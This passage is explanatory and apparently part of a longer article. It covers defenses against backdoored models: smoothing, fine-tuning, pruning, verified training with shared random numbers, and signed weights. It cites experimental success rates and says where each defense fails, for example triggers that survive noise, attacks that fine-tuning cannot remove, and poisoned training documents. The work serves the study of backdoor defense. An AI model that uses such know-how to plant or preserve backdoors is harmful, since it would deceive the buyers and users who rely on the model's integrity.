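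The theorem guarantees an answer within δ only if most of the model's outputs are within δ/(20n) of the correct ones. For δ = 0.1 and n = 200, this tolerance is 0.000025. The attacker can still choose the answer within the margin δ. If the noise in the correct answers is not malicious, a second method uses labelled examples to remove systematic bias and reduces the error's growth from order n to order n^0.9.

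For polynomials of degree k, the defender queries k + 1 points on the line and fits a curve. The error can then grow by a factor of about (nk²)^k, which is 640,000 for a quadratic function of 200 variables, ignoring constants.

### Rebuilding the whole model

Another method in the 2024 paper produces a complete clean model when inputs consist of n values, each 1 or −1, and all combinations are equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of these values, such as x₁·x₄·x₇. The method applies if the correct answers are close to a function whose nonzero weights all have a magnitude of at least some τ.

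Any sufficiently accurate model must give substantial weight to the same products, whatever its supplier did on rare inputs. A standard algorithm finds these products by querying the model. The defender then discards the model and estimates the weights from their own labelled examples. The supplier's model determines only which products are used, so the rebuilt model has almost exactly the same distribution whichever sufficiently accurate model the supplier delivered.

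Defending a model without first finding the backdoor can take much less computation than learning from scratch. For decision trees of depth log₂ n, the defense takes polynomial time, while known methods that learn from random examples alone take about n^(log n) steps, or 2 × 10^13 for n = 100. The supplied model must have an error rate of order 1/n², so for n = 100, it can be wrong on only about one input in 10,000, ignoring constants.

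A buyer can check the model's accuracy with random labelled examples, but generally has to assume that the correct answers follow the required pattern. The correct answers in image recognition and language do not obviously follow it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such defenses could eventually work on real systems.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

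Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) propose a defence that makes weaker assumptions about the correct answers. The defender adds random noise to several copies of the input, runs the model on each, and averages the outputs, a method called smoothing. Two inputs that are much closer together than the noise radius σ then get almost the same output, however maliciously someone built the model. The defence needs only a constant number of queries. If the correct answers and the distribution of inputs are sufficiently smooth, accuracy falls only slightly, though it falls further as σ grows.

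The guarantee covers triggers that change the input by much less than σ. An attacker who knows σ can use a larger change, or encode a signature trigger so that it survives the noise. The defender also has to choose σ without knowing the trigger.

In high dimensions, even a faint trigger can require a large σ. In experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, the trigger could change each colour value of a pixel by up to 24/255, on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 such values, so a trigger that changes them all by this much has a length of 5.2. With normally distributed noise, smoothing guarantees that this trigger moves the average output by less than half its range only if σ, the standard deviation of the noise in each value, is at least 3.9. That is almost four times the difference between black and white, so the picture would be unrecognisable. Weaker noise might disrupt the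 trigger in practice, but without this guarantee.

Smoothing also fails against a different kind of backdoor. The supplier of a fraud-screening model could make it approve every tax return close to that of a favoured person. Such returns are so rare that accuracy hardly changes. Nearby inputs still get the same answer, as the theorem guarantees, but that answer is wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) give this as the main reason for querying individually random points instead of points near the suspicious input.

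### Fine-tuning, pruning and noise

Buyers who know nothing about the mathematical form of the correct answers can still try to damage the backdoor by altering the model. Choudhary and colleagues tried fine-tuning on about 390 to 730 clean images, training only the fully connected layers, which are the ones their attack changes. The table shows the average attack success rates, in percent.

| Data and network | Before fine-tuning | After 20 passes through the data |
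|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 99.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| SVHN, ViT | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB, ViT | 70.8 | 56.2 |

Fine-tuning almost completely removed the backdoor from ResNet-18 on SVHN and from the ConvNet on GTSRB. In the ConvNet, the trigger then worked less often than it had on the original clean model. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning had practically no effect on two of the three networks. Neither the type of network nor the dataset alone predicts how well fine-tuning removes the backdoor.

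A defender without the trigger can't measure these success rates, and clean accuracy is a misleading substitute. After one pass through the data, the ConvNet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.1 to 79.1 percent, close to the original 80.2 percent. To a defender, the model would appear to have recovered, but the backdoor still worked almost every time.

A defender who knew that this attack changes only the final layer of ResNet-18 and the ViT could do better by discarding that layer and training a new one on clean images. This would remove everything the attacker planted, although the trigger might still exploit natural weaknesses in the features. It would not help against an attacker who had changed earlier layers.

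In the tests by Eggen and colleagues, pruning was especially inconsistent. For a ViT that classified blood cells, it reduced the attack success rate from 98 to 44 percent, still above the 25 percent for the same trigger on a clean model. For a ResNet18 that mistook lymphocytes for debris, it raised the rate from 88 to 99 percent. Pruning removes neurons inactive on clean inputs, whereas this backdoor strengthens a direction the model needs to tell its classes apart.

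Adding noise to the weights reduced one ResNet18 backdoor's success rate from 90 to 55 percent, close to the 49 percent for a clean model, but left several others above 90 percent. Eggen and colleagues note that fine-tuning always works if it runs long enough, because it eventually amounts to training the model again. They limited it to five passes through the data to reflect what a buyer could afford. Guaranteeing removal may therefore cost nearly as much as the training that the buyer wanted to avoid by using someone else's model.

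None of these remedies has a general guarantee. Fine-tuning can't have one, because an attacker can use the 2022 construction that resists gradient descent to build a network that fine-tuning leaves unchanged. Choudhary and colleagues nevertheless conclude that researchers should put more effort into removing backdoors without detecting them, and cite the 2024 work as a starting point.

### Supplying the random numbers

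A buyer who can influence training can prevent some backdoors instead of removing them. Kaneko lists the routes by which information about a trigger rule can enter a model: the labels of poisoned data, training inputs optimised for the rule, the random numbers used in training, direct changes to the weights, a secret supplied when the model runs, and an outside service that the model calls. Each control blocks only some of these routes.

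The attacks on random features and the planted first layer of Bogdanov and colleagues require the attacker to control the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest three ways to take this control away: the buyer can supply the random numbers, the supplier can prove that they drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them together. In a simple version of the third method, each server commits to a secret number before any server reveals its own, and they then add the numbers modulo a fixed value. The sum is random as long as at least one server is honest and all of them reveal their numbers.

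The buyer also needs evidence that the supplier used these random numbers, because the supplier could otherwise deliver weights from a different run. For a small model, the buyer could repeat the training and compare the results, but this takes as much computation as the original training. In verified training, the supplier instead provides a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data and random numbers. The buyer can check this proof with much less computation than the training required.

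Verified training and honest random numbers together rule out both direct changes to the weights and the planted random layers. This holds for any type of model, as long as both sides fix the training program in advance. The main burden is on the supplier, because producing the proof takes considerably more work than honest training. Goldwasser and colleagues hope the technology will eventually make this practical.

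The proof doesn't establish that the data are clean. If someone has put a few hundred poisoned documents into the agreed dataset, a model trained honestly on it will learn the backdoor, and the proof will still be valid. A buyer who collects data from the public internet therefore has to screen it. Screening is easier before training than after, since methods such as spectral signatures need the training examples. Kaneko's result gives some reassurance about poisoned labels, because a defender with enough labelled examples of the trigger can learn any rule that entered the model through labels alone.

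### Signing the weights

Digital signatures can protect a model after training. The publisher signs a hash of the weights, and anyone who downloads the model can check the signature against the file. If someone at a repository has added a neuron or replaced the file, the check fails. The check works for every type of model and takes almost no computation compared with running it.

A signature identifies who released the weights, not how they were trained. A publisher can sign a backdoored model knowingly, or unknowingly if the model learnt the backdoor from poisoned data. The buyer also has to trust that nobody has stolen the signing key. Signatures are therefore most useful to buyers who trust the original developer but not everyone who handled the file afterwards.

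The last two routes on Kaneko's list lie partly outside the weights. A white-box defender can read a secret in the system prompt, but a model that consults an outside service could rely on that service to recognize the trigger. Kaneko excludes such systems from the theorem and treats them as a problem of controlling network connections. An operator can block this route by running the model without access to services it doesn't need.

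Verified training suits a buyer who needs only computing power and can specify everything else. Most organisations that obtain a large model also want the supplier to choose the data, architecture and training methods. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case much harder and leave it open. The supplier could prove that they trained the model exactly as they said, but the buyer would still have to determine whether the supplier's choices introduced a backdoor.
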